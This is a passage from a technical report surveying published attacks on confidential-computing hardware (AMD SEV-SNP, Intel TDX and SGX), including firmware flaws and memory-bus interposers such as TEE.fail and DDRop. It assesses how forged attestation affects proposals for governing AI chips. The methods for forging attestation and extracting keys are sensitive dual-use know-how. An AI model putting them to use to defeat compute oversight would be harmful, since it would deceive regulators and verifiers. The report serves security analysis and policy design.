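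This reasoning assumes that the operator wants to keep its firmware current. If an honest operator does so and also protects the firmware from changes, an outside attacker who breaks into the server might be unable to use the old attack. A dishonest operator, however, decides which firmware its own server starts. It can return to the 2021 version, extract the secret, reinstall the current version and send a verifier reports that pass every check.

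Neither reply announces a fix for BadFuse. Shen and Qin propose write-protecting the fuses, enabling error checks that AMD designed but left disabled, and changing how the chip derives its keys. Most of these changes require altering the hardware or code fixed in it, so they would protect only later chips. Trust renewal doesn't help existing chips, because it derives new keys from the same root secret. A verifier that distrusts the operator therefore can't make a Milan report reliable by requiring a particular patch level.

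Genoa and Turin check their firmware more thoroughly, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin don't report whether BadFuse would work on them. BadFuse needs code running on the security processor, and the more serious of the two flaws that AMD disclosed in May might have allowed that on both generations. If the fuses in Genoa and Turin are as exposed as Milan's, an operator could perhaps downgrade one of these chips to firmware from before December 2025 and extract its secret too.

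AMD responded differently to another attack that Shen reported, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026). The attack targets the security processor and requires physical access. AMD considers it out of scope but released mitigations anyway, for Milan as well as the newer generations. On Milan, the update doesn't change the bootloader's version number, so a verifier has to look for a separate marker in the attestation report.

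### TDXdown, TDXploit and live migration

Researchers have attacked TDX by closely monitoring VMs and by manipulating the TDX module. The first approach relies on single-stepping, in which the hypervisor interrupts a VM after every instruction or nearly every one. After each interruption, the hypervisor can measure the last instruction's effects, such as which part of the cache it touched, so side channels that are normally too noisy become precise. The SEV-Step tool single-steps AMD's VMs.

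The TDX module includes countermeasures meant to detect or disrupt single-stepping. Swidowski and colleagues note that TDXdown (2024) and TDXploit (2025) both got around them. The attacks leak secrets from programs whose timing or memory use depends on those secrets, such as carelessly written encryption code. They don't let the hypervisor change the VM or break the enclave that signs TDX quotes. Better countermeasures in the module can make the attacks harder, but the lasting defence is to write the VM's software so that its timing and memory use don't depend on secrets. Google's review excluded attacks that observe memory access, so its results don't indicate how much of this problem remains.

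CVE-2025-30513, a flaw that Google and Intel disclosed on February 10, 2026, was far more serious. It involved live migration, which moves a running VM from one server to another so that a cloud company can repair a machine without interrupting its customers. The TDX module on the first server encrypts the VM's memory and settings, the two hypervisors transfer the encrypted data, and the module on the second server rebuilds the VM.

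One of the settings is debug mode, which must be off in a VM that can migrate. The receiving module enforced this rule as each setting arrived but never checked the complete set. Because the import could pause partway through, a hostile hypervisor on the receiving side could turn on debug mode during a pause, and the module would still complete the import.

Debug mode gave the hypervisor the key to the migration data, and with it everything in the VM, as the reviewers demonstrated with a working attack. Google's researchers explained in a blog post quoted by SecurityWeek that a migration can happen at any point in a VM's life, so the VM could already have passed attestation and hold its customer's secrets. The sending and receiving servers could also be the same machine, so the operator could start a migration, never finish it, and keep reading the VM's memory while the VM ran.

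Only VMs that their owners had made migratable were vulnerable, and the attestation report shows this setting. A careful verifier could therefore have refused such VMs before anyone knew about the flaw. A GPU server would lose little from this refusal, because the migration data covers the VM's memory and processor state but not a GPU's contents or session keys. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to keep reviewing their migration settings even on repaired machines, since a lax policy could allow a VM to move to an unrepaired machine.

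Intel (2026) rates the flaw 8.4 out of 10 and lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the Xeon 6 family as affected. These include Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, the two Intel generations on Nvidia's current list. Intel sent out repaired modules between September and December 2025 but planned to start trust renewal only after the public disclosure. For up to five months after the first repairs, verifiers relying on Intel's patch-level list therefore had no reason to refuse a machine that still had the flaw. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against its confidential VM customers, but this is only weak evidence about other operators.

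The review also found four less serious vulnerabilities, all of which leaked the TDX module's own memory. Valamehr, who leads a security research group at Intel, reports in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (2026) that Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities. He counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements, some of which Intel may address in later releases.

### Whether software attacks are a passing problem

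A chip maker can patch a software flaw and let verifiers check for the patch, which suggests that such attacks matter only for a while, and the recent record partly supports this. AMD sent out its Turin fix for Fabricked 139 days before publication, and Intel also repaired its module before the attacks on it were published. Google had protected its AMD machines before it told customers about Fabricked. If an operator had kept its servers up to date and the verifier had required the newest versions, most of the attacks in this section would have been useless by the time their details became public.

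Owners had less time to install fixes than AMD's dates suggest, because those dates mark when server makers received the firmware. SGX.Fail found that AMD microcode took a median of 98 days to reach a BIOS update. At that pace, a typical Turin owner would have had about 41 days to install the Fabricked fix before the attack became public. No fix was available for the first 115 days after researchers reported Fabricked to AMD, so anyone who had found the flaw independently could have used it during that time.

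Researchers also keep finding flaws in new versions of TDX. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud found ten vulnerabilities in TDX 1.0 before its release. The next version added 34,862 lines of code to the module, largely for live migration and for running VMs inside VMs. Microsoft researchers then spent four months reviewing that version with Intel, paying particular attention to live migration, and found several more vulnerabilities. The flaw that exposed entire VMs was still in the production release when Google examined it in 2025. These findings show that careful reviews miss flaws and that new features introduce more. They don't show whether TDX is getting better or worse, since each review covered different code with different methods.

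AMD's record is similar. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed EPYC flaws found in its own and outside audits, and by August it had published at least five more notices on EPYC security flaws. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and one of the May findings all targeted the way the security processor sets up or reaches memory that the host can influence, and patching one route to the ownership table did not close the next.

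Which attacks get published also depends on what researchers can inspect. AMD released part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, and the researcher Dohrmann then found several errors in it, including typos and missing input checks. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test Intel's start-up process for a weakness like Fabricked but gave up because Intel keeps the relevant parts closed. Google's 2023 review considered hostile motherboard firmware and found no weakness, though the reviewers called the lack of documentation a problem. The shorter list of start-up attacks on Intel is therefore weak evidence that Intel's start-up is safer.

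AI tools may also speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Google's team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM to analyse the code and search the specifications, and Intel plans to adopt some of the same techniques. Both companies present this as a gain for defenders, which is true as long as defenders look for flaws first, but attackers can buy similar tools.

So a single software flaw usually stops being a threat once it is patched, provided that the verifier keeps its list of accepted versions current. There is no sign that new flaws will stop appearing, though. Patching also doesn't solve the Milan extraction, because an operator with the root secret can claim to have the patch without installing it.

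### The attacks compared

"Not shown" means that the published attack did not include a forged report.

| Attack | Year | Processors | Kind of failure | Forged report | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2023 | AMD Milan | Computation altered | Not shown | Yes, by microcode |
| Heckler | 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX | Computation altered | Not shown | Only in the VM's own software |
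| TDXdown | 2024 | Intel TDX | Secrets leaked | Not shown | Partly, and the VM's software must avoid leaks |
| TDXploit | 2025 | Intel TDX | Secrets leaked | Not shown | Partly, and the VM's software must avoid leaks |
| EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161) | 2025 | AMD Milan, Genoa and Turin | Secrets exposed, computation altered | Not shown | Yes, by microcode |
| Heracles | 2025 | AMD processors that let the host read ciphertext | Secrets leaked | Not shown | By ciphertext hiding, on recent processors only |
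| RMPocalypse | 2025 | AMD Milan, Genoa and Turin | Secrets exposed, computation altered | Possible, through control of the ownership table | Yes, by firmware |
| StackWarp | 2026 | AMD Milan, Genoa and Turin | Secrets exposed, computation altered | Not shown | Yes, by microcode |
| TDX live migration (CVE-2025-30513) | 2026 | Intel Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Xeon 6 | Secrets exposed, computation altered | Not shown | Yes, by a new TDX module |
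| Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) | 2026 | AMD Milan, Genoa and Turin, tested on Turin | Secrets exposed, computation altered, evidence forged | Yes, but only with the chip's true patch level | Yes, by firmware |
| Milan root-secret extraction | 2026 | AMD Milan | Evidence forged | Yes, with any patch level | No |

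## Attacks on the memory bus

Chip makers have fixed most of the software flaws in confidential VMs with new firmware, but they have no such fix for most attacks on the memory bus, the wires that connect a processor to its memory modules. Researchers have published at least six major attacks of this kind since 2019, and the equipment needed has become much cheaper. The two most recent work on processors that Nvidia now supports as hosts for its GPUs.

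### What server processors gave up

A processor works on a TEE's data in plaintext and encrypts it before sending it to the memory modules. The modules sit in sockets on the motherboard, where the operator's staff can reach them, so the encryption has to withstand someone who can see and alter all the traffic on the memory bus.

The first SGX processors largely protected enclave data in memory from the machine's operator. According to Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, the processor encrypted each block of enclave data and added a tag that would expose any change to the block. It also recorded each block's latest version in a tree, whose top stayed inside the processor, out of the operator's reach. If someone put an old copy of a block back into memory, the processor would reject it because it did not match the record. *TEE Anchor*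 notes that the encryption also varied with every write, so repeated data did not look the same in memory.

These checks take up space and slow the processor, because it has to store, fetch and compare the records along with the data, and a larger memory needs a larger tree. When Lee and colleagues wrote, no Intel processor could hold more than 93.5 MB of enclave data in protected memory. The limit later reached 512 MB, which is enough for an enclave that guards a few keys but far too little for a virtual machine that loads a large language model. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel raised the limit to 1 TB on its server processors by giving up integrity and replay protection and using deterministic encryption.

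Current AMD processors encrypt memory in much the same way, so on both makers' servers, identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext. The processors also keep no record of versions, so they no longer guarantee freshness, meaning that data read from memory is the latest version written. *When Memory Lies*, a talk about the BadRAM attack, points out that the design relies on access controls, such as AMD's ownership table, to make up for the weaker encryption. Those controls work inside the processor, so they don't stop someone who has attached a device to the memory bus.

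If a confidential VM writes a block of zeros to an address, then ones, then zeros again, an observer on the memory bus of an early SGX machine would see three unrelated blocks of ciphertext, A, B and C. On a current server, the observer would see A, B and A. They would learn, without breaking the encryption, that the third write restored the original value and that the value in between was different.

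Repeated ciphertexts can reveal data because many values in a program come from a short list. If a block holds a yes-or-no answer, an observer who has matched each answer to its ciphertext can read every later answer at that address. For a longer list, the attacker builds a dictionary that pairs each possible value with its ciphertext. Encryption keys have too many possible values to list, but a calculation that uses a key often passes through a small set of intermediate values, and researchers have recovered keys by recognising those.

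The same three writes show why freshness matters. If an attacker puts the recorded B back into memory after the third write, or stops that write from arriving, the processor reads ones where the program wrote zeros. B is genuine ciphertext for that address, so it decrypts properly and the processor reports no error.

WireTap, TEE.fail and the 2020 off-chip attack only read traffic on the memory bus. BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop change what memory returns, so the attacker can interfere with a computation without first stealing a key.

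### The off-chip attack of 2020

Lee and colleagues attacked an SGX machine that still had the stronger encryption, so they could not use the data on the bus. They used the memory addresses instead, which the processor sends unencrypted because ordinary memory modules could not decrypt them. They placed an interposer between a memory module and its socket before the machine started, recorded the traffic and analysed it afterwards.

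Lee and colleagues tested the attack on Hunspell, a spell checker, and Memcached, a program that keeps data in memory for quick access. Both look things up in tables, so where they read in memory depends on the word or record they are looking for. The attack recovered most of the sensitive data with high accuracy from a single run of the victim program and caused no interference the victim could detect. The same weakness might expose prompts on a GPU server, since software in the VM splits each prompt into pieces and usually looks them up in a table, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

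The main expense was the analyser that records the signals, one model of which cost $170,000. Chuang and colleagues use this figure to show how far the price has since fallen, and call it vastly overestimated. But Lee and colleagues also listed two analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so the attack probably cost less in 2019 than the purchase price suggests.

Intel acknowledged that the attack was valid. The attack remains hard to prevent because software whose memory reads don't depend on secret data runs much more slowly, and encrypting the addresses would require memory modules that can decrypt them.

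### BadRAM and Battering RAM

Every memory module has a small configuration chip that stores the module's size, and the processor reads it at start-up. In December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham published BadRAM, an attack that used a module whose chip reported more memory than the module had. As a result, some of the processor's addresses led to the same memory cells as others. The hypervisor could then reach data through a duplicate address, or alias, even if SEV-SNP's ownership table guarded the original address.

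The equipment cost less than $10. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any VM that SEV protected. AMD nonetheless rated the flaw medium severity, which ITPro attributes to the high barrier for attackers.

The attack doesn't always require physical access. According to Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024), some manufacturers leave the memory module's configuration chip unlocked, for instance so that gamers can control the module's coloured lights. An administrator could then rewrite the chip's contents from software. Otherwise the attacker needs physical access to the machine once, or a chance to tamper with the module before someone installs it.

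Intel's newer systems fared better against BadRAM. In *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, Wilke (2025) attributes this to a check for memory aliases when an SGX or TDX machine starts. AMD responded with new firmware that also checks for aliases at start-up, so BadRAM is the only attack described here that a verifier can exclude by requiring repaired firmware.

The KU Leuven team then built Battering RAM, an interposer that defeats such checks. It behaves like an ordinary connector while the firmware looks for aliases, then creates them once the machine is running. The interposer cost $50, according to the talk abstract reposted by cysecstream (2026), and fits only DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 modules in current servers. KU Leuven quotes Van Bulck, one of the researchers, as saying that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the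 motherboard.

On Intel servers, Battering RAM let the researchers read and write any SGX-protected memory. Server SGX encrypts the memory of all enclaves with a single key, so ciphertext from one enclave decrypts correctly inside another. The researchers could extract the machine's provisioning key. On AMD servers, the interposer gave access to memory that SEV-SNP should have protected.

Both companies said on the day of publication that attacks requiring physical access were out of scope, and SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix the problem. AMD accepts in its bulletin on memory aliasing that the method might compromise the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP VMs. AMD doesn't name the attack there, but it thanks several of the same researchers. Intel recommended a memory protection mode called cryptographic integrity, which adds protection against aliases.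 The mode is available on Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, but Battering RAM targeted an older generation that uses DDR4, so owners of those machines would have to replace them to follow the advice. Of the processors on Nvidia's list, only AMD's Milan uses DDR4.

### WireTap

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap at about the same time as Battering RAM. Their interposer read traffic on the memory bus without altering it. They built a dictionary of ciphertexts on a DDR4 server with SGX and used it to recover the key that signs the machine's SGX quotes. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the set-up at less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics, and Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* puts the attack time at about 45 minutes.

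The researchers tried the stolen key on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Secret Network's test network accepted a forged attestation and released its consensus seed, the network's master secret. ÆPIC Leak had exposed the live network's seed in 2022. The WireTap paper advises networks to restrict who can join as a trusted node.

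Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for either WireTap or Battering RAM. It reasoned that it had never promised integrity or replay protection against a physical attacker for this type of memory encryption, and that it had published this limit in 2021. A verifier using a tool that scans the catalogue for open flaws will therefore find nothing about these attacks.

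### TEE.fail

WireTap and Battering RAM both needed DDR4, so they did not threaten current servers, which use DDR5. TEE.fail, disclosed on October 28, 2025, works on DDR5. Chuang and colleagues, from the same universities as the WireTap team, built the first interposer for DDR5 server memory. They spent less than $1,000 and bought old analysers second-hand, which they say puts the attack within reach of hobbyists. They demonstrated it on Emerald Rapids and on AMD's Zen 5 generation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists Sapphire Rapids and the Xeon 6 family among the affected platforms.

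The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as access to the hardware, because the interposer monitors only one of a server's many memory channels. The researchers changed the operating system so that the data they wanted travelled over that channel.

The researchers extracted Intel's provisioning key by watching the memory traffic of the enclave that holds it. When the enclave signs something, it repeatedly reads values from a short table, in an order that depends on a secret number. The researchers built a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, used it to recognise each value as it crossed the bus, and reconstructed the number. They needed only one signature to recover the key.

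Well-written cryptographic code hides its timing and memory-read pattern, but that did not help here because the ciphertext itself revealed the values. The machine was fully patched and had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate".

The stolen key let the researchers sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. They produced a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification as "UpToDate". Intel's certificate for the stolen key was genuine, so the verifier's checks of the signature, certificates and patch level all passed.

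Schneier puts the time needed at three minutes, while the Ethereum forum post gives about 15. Either would fit into a maintenance visit, although the equipment is bulky and the researchers had to slow the memory down for their old analysers to keep up. The slowdown is of little help to a verifier, because the operator can steal the key on a workbench before the first inspection, then remove the equipment and run the memory at full speed again.

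To get past a verifier that compares chip identifiers, an operator would have to steal a key from each of the 1,250 servers in the earlier example. At 15 minutes apiece, that would take about 313 hours, or eight working weeks for one person, not counting preparation. Intel could revoke the keys only if it learned of the thefts.

**GPU attestation without a protected GPU.** Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services, offers a software kit called dstack for running applications in TDX VMs. The researchers used their forged TDX evidence to break the guarantees of every application that relies on dstack. They then obtained a GPU attestation from another computer and presented it as their own, which worked because nothing in the GPU's report ties it to a particular CPU.

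The researchers demonstrated the result on two applications, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents for running code) and one that gives users access to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran with no TEE protection. A user of the language model would have believed that the operator could not see their prompts. The researchers did not have to break anything in the Nvidia GPU, because its report was authentic and described a real chip in the right mode, but that chip was not doing the work.

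BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They attacked a non-production instance, according to the forum post.

The researchers attacked Secret Network without using the provisioning key. They read a private key directly from the network's own enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would therefore not be enough, because any enclave or VM that performs cryptography in memory is a similar target.

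AMD's Turin processors support ciphertext hiding, the defence against Heracles, but they still send the ciphertext over the bus, where the interposer can record it. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential VM, even though that code is written to resist timing attacks. These keys belonged to the customer's software, and the experiment did not recover the key an AMD chip uses to sign its attestation reports. It also does not show whether an interposer could recover a GPU's session keys, because OpenSSL protects much of the GPU traffic with AES, whereas the researchers attacked signatures.

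Intel said the work did not change its view that such attacks were out of scope. AMD also considered them out of scope and said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for that reason. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

### DDRop

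TEE.fail could read secrets from a DDR5 server but could not change its memory. DDR5's new command format had also made Battering RAM's alias trick impractical. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google found another way to alter memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) describes an interposer that drops chosen writes. The paper is due at the ACM CCS security conference in November.

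Memory modules check the commands they receive and discard damaged ones. The DDRop interposer makes a module discard a valid write and keeps the error signal from reaching the processor. In the three-write example, the attacker could make the module discard the final write of zeros, and the program would keep reading ones. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data is still correctly encrypted.

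The parts for the board cost $159 per system when bought for ten systems, excluding development and assembly. The board is compact, takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, so it avoids the bulk and slowdown of TEE.fail. After one visit to install it, the attacker does everything else through software. This requires control of the basic firmware and of either the operating system or the hypervisor, which the operator always has.

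On Intel servers, the researchers targeted the tables that map a VM's addresses to physical memory. Only the TDX module may change these tables. When the module sets up a new one, it first writes empty entries. By dropping these writes, the attacker leaves in place older contents they chose, which lets a VM they control reach any address in the server's memory. This step succeeded every time.

They used this access in two ways:

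- **Switching on debug mode in somebody else's VM.** The attacker overwrites part of the victim's settings. They don't have the victim's key, so the new data decrypts to noise, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. The hypervisor can then copy the VM's memory in plaintext and put the original settings back. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status is unchanged.
- **Forging a launch measurement.** The attacker starts a VM with a backdoor and replaces its measurement with that of an approved VM. The TDX module then returns a valid report containing the false value, and the VM passes remote attestation.

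The debug-mode attack worked only under TDX's default memory protection, logical integrity. Cryptographic integrity, the mode Intel recommended after Battering RAM, would prevent the attacker from tampering with a VM that uses a different key. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker's own VM has legitimate access to the key it uses.

The stronger mode helps a cloud customer protect a VM that is already running. It helps much less when a verifier releases a model's decryption key to any server with the right measurement, because the operator can present a rogue VM and receive the key.

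Fabricked had a similar effect on AMD processors, but AMD fixed it, and a verifier can require the fixed version. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch can repair DDRop, and that its effect on SEV-SNP is more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on both Intel and AMD processors, but they report forged evidence only for TDX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and again placed them outside their threat models.

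Because DDRop does not steal a key, each forged measurement requires a real server with an interposer inside. Equipping all 1,250 servers in the example would cost about $199,000 in parts, which is little compared with the price of 10,000 GPUs, but an inspector could find the interposers.

### The six attacks compared

| Attack | Method | Processors attacked | Equipment cost | Most serious result | What might reveal it |
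|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip attack (2020) | Watches addresses | Intel SGX, DDR4 | $170,000 to buy an analyser, or $6,500 to $8,000 a month to rent one | Most of the sensitive data in two applications | The interposer |
| BadRAM (2024) | Alters memory | AMD SEV-SNP | Under $10 | Forged attestation reports | Firmware without the start-up check |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Alters memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | $50 | SGX provisioning key | The interposer, or one chip's identity on many reports |
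| WireTap (2025) | Watches data | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | One chip's identity on many reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Watches data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Provisioning key and forged TDX quotes | One chip's identity on many reports |
| DDRop (2026) | Alters memory | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 in parts | Forged launch measurement on TDX | The interposer |

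### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD have responded to nearly all of these attacks by saying that an attacker who can open the server is outside the threat model, and that whoever runs the data centre must keep such people out.

This position is more reasonable than the researchers' headlines suggest. Most customers rent from a large cloud company that guards its buildings, has contracts with its customers and would lose a lot if its staff stole from them. Those customers have most reason to fear a hacker who has taken over the cloud's software, a dishonest administrator working remotely, or another customer on the same machine. TDX and SEV-SNP address all three. An attacker has to get into the building to use an interposer, and most of these attacks also require control of the server's software.

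Intel's weaker encryption allows confidential VMs large enough to feed a modern GPU, which the old design's 512 MB limit would have ruled out. AMD disclosed the encryption's limitation in 2020 and Intel did so in 2021, before researchers exploited it. AMD also fixed BadRAM and released mitigations for a physical attack on its security processor, though it considered that attack out of scope. Shen and Qin fairly call this selective, but no firmware could stop most of the attacks AMD leaves unfixed.

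The researchers respond by pointing to how companies sell and use these products. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider". Physical access to the server is one of the main things that separates a cloud provider from a remote hacker, so a guarantee that excludes it covers only part of that promise. Chuang and colleagues make the same point about blockchain projects, many of which let machines join from anywhere and use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operators.

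The history of SGX supports them. In 2019, Lee and colleagues could describe its threat model as trusting nothing outside the processor package, including memory. Intel kept the SGX name on its server processors but dropped the protections that had made this description plausible, and it has discontinued the consumer version that had them. A buyer who knew only the older design could easily have missed the change.

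Defenders of TEE products have also argued that such attacks need a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment, which is hard to maintain now that the designs for a $159 board are public. The argument was reasonable for attacks that used a $170,000 analyser. Good data-centre security doesn't cover every route either. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering while a server is in transit, and access that a government compels. An honest operator could unknowingly install a memory module that somebody had modified before delivery, and its guards would have no reason to stop it.

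Attestation can't make up for this, because an attestation report contains no information about a machine's physical security. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical security of the platforms they trust, and suggests that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. This helps if the owner is an honest cloud company, but it doesn't protect against an owner who attacks its own machines.

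Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who the adversary is. Intel and AMD are probably right that these attacks are a tolerable risk for a company renting capacity from a reputable cloud. For a regulator or a treaty inspector, however, the party under suspicion is the operator, who has physical access to the machines. The two sides barely disagree about that case, since Intel and AMD don't claim that their processors withstand such an operator. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future, and *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes.

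## What each kind of break does to governance by attestation

An operator that can forge its CPUs' attestation evidence can defeat some proposals for governing AI chips, but the forgery barely affects others. Much depends on whether a proposal puts its check in the host CPU, in the GPU or in hardware that nobody has built yet.

### What the proposals rely on

Early proposals put the check in the AI chip. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where a regulator required one, a valid operating licence. Users would also prove facts about their training runs, such as the amount of computation, from inside a TEE. The report's summary doesn't mention the host CPU. It warns that chip makers don't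 usually design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them.

In 2024, Kulp and others at RAND, a US research institute, examined offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working normally unless it regularly receives a fresh licence. Their paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed delivering a minimal version as a firmware update, and estimated that existing chips with certain common security features could support it within a year. Breaking the host CPU does little against such a scheme if the regulator signs the licences and the GPU checks them itself. The operator can't forge a licence, and blocking new ones only disables the GPU. But a licence doesn't control what the chip computes while it runs.

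The scheme is also only as strong as the GPU's own defences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) builds on earlier work on a firmware off-switch, but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat that switch at a single point. It proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each checking for authorisation.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) also rely on new hardware in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the idea as sealing each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that watches every instruction and data transfer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building this into new chips and adding it to existing ones. An earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that there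 be no technically viable way around the check, even for an attacker capable of highly sophisticated physical tampering, unless the tampering permanently disables the device. Intel and AMD promise nothing close to this. The design is still a concept, but it would depend much less on the host, because a compromised CPU would still have to send its instructions past the supervising processor.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to the host CPU. It describes six layers of verification, one of which relies on AI chips that sign certificates showing which code, data and models they used. That layer requires both the CPUs and the AI chips to have secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved system software. Without it, the paper notes, "a malicious CPU could provide unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip". The paper suggests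 that chips could check one another's certificates, or that the main CPU could keep a list of the chips in its cluster. The list is no help if the main CPU is compromised, and a CPU that received its certificate before the operator compromised it would still hold the certificate afterwards.

Baker and colleagues doubt that today's AI chips are secure enough for this layer, and say that the same doubts apply "especially" to CPUs. They expect that, without a major effort, such checks will have design flaws that nobody can repair. They estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

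Other proposals don't address the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls Nvidia's H100 mode the most relevant to AI governance because its TEE is on the AI chip, and rates a CPU-based alternative lower for that reason. A regulator who relied on this ranking might check the GPU's report carefully and the CPU's report hardly at all, even though the H100 takes its instructions from a VM that only the CPU protects.

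Many AI services can't yet supply this evidence anyway. Google and Amazon both sell confidential computing to cloud customers, but according to *Beyond Training*, neither company's main service for running AI models offers it to customers who use the models through the API.

Some recently proposed verification methods don't rely on the server's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records a cluster's network traffic. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud companies report each customer's total computation twice a year, supported by billing and usage records.

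Treaty designers rarely rely on attestation alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include checks built into the chips, and all four also include on-site inspectors and monitoring devices outside the chips. Breaking the CPU's protection would therefore remove one layer of these agreements but leave the inspectors and outside devices in place. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient ends with shutting down a whole facility, which the operator can't prevent by forging attestation reports.

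### Rules on where chips are

The US Chip Security Act addresses a narrower problem, the diversion of advanced chips legally sold abroad. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

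The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 leaves the method open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and a chip's responses to a ping as possible methods. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the auditors came.

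In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account.

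By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had approved attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Nvidia had already said on November 30 that it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the total that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

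### Which chips exist, and where they are

A verifier who wants to know which GPUs an operator has can rely mainly on the GPUs' own identity keys, which remain good evidence even if the CPU's protection is broken. If the operator in the earlier example defeated that protection in all 1,250 servers, it still couldn't fake a GPU, because each GPU report needs a key fused into a real Nvidia chip, and none of the attacks described earlier extracted one. It also couldn't pass off one chip as two, because the same identity would appear twice. So if the verifier receives reports from 10,000 different GPUs, all containing its latest random number, the operator has access to 10,000 genuine chips.

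The GPU's key doesn't show where the chip is or what it is doing. With a forged CPU report, the operator can claim that a GPU is in a declared server when it is in another building or country.

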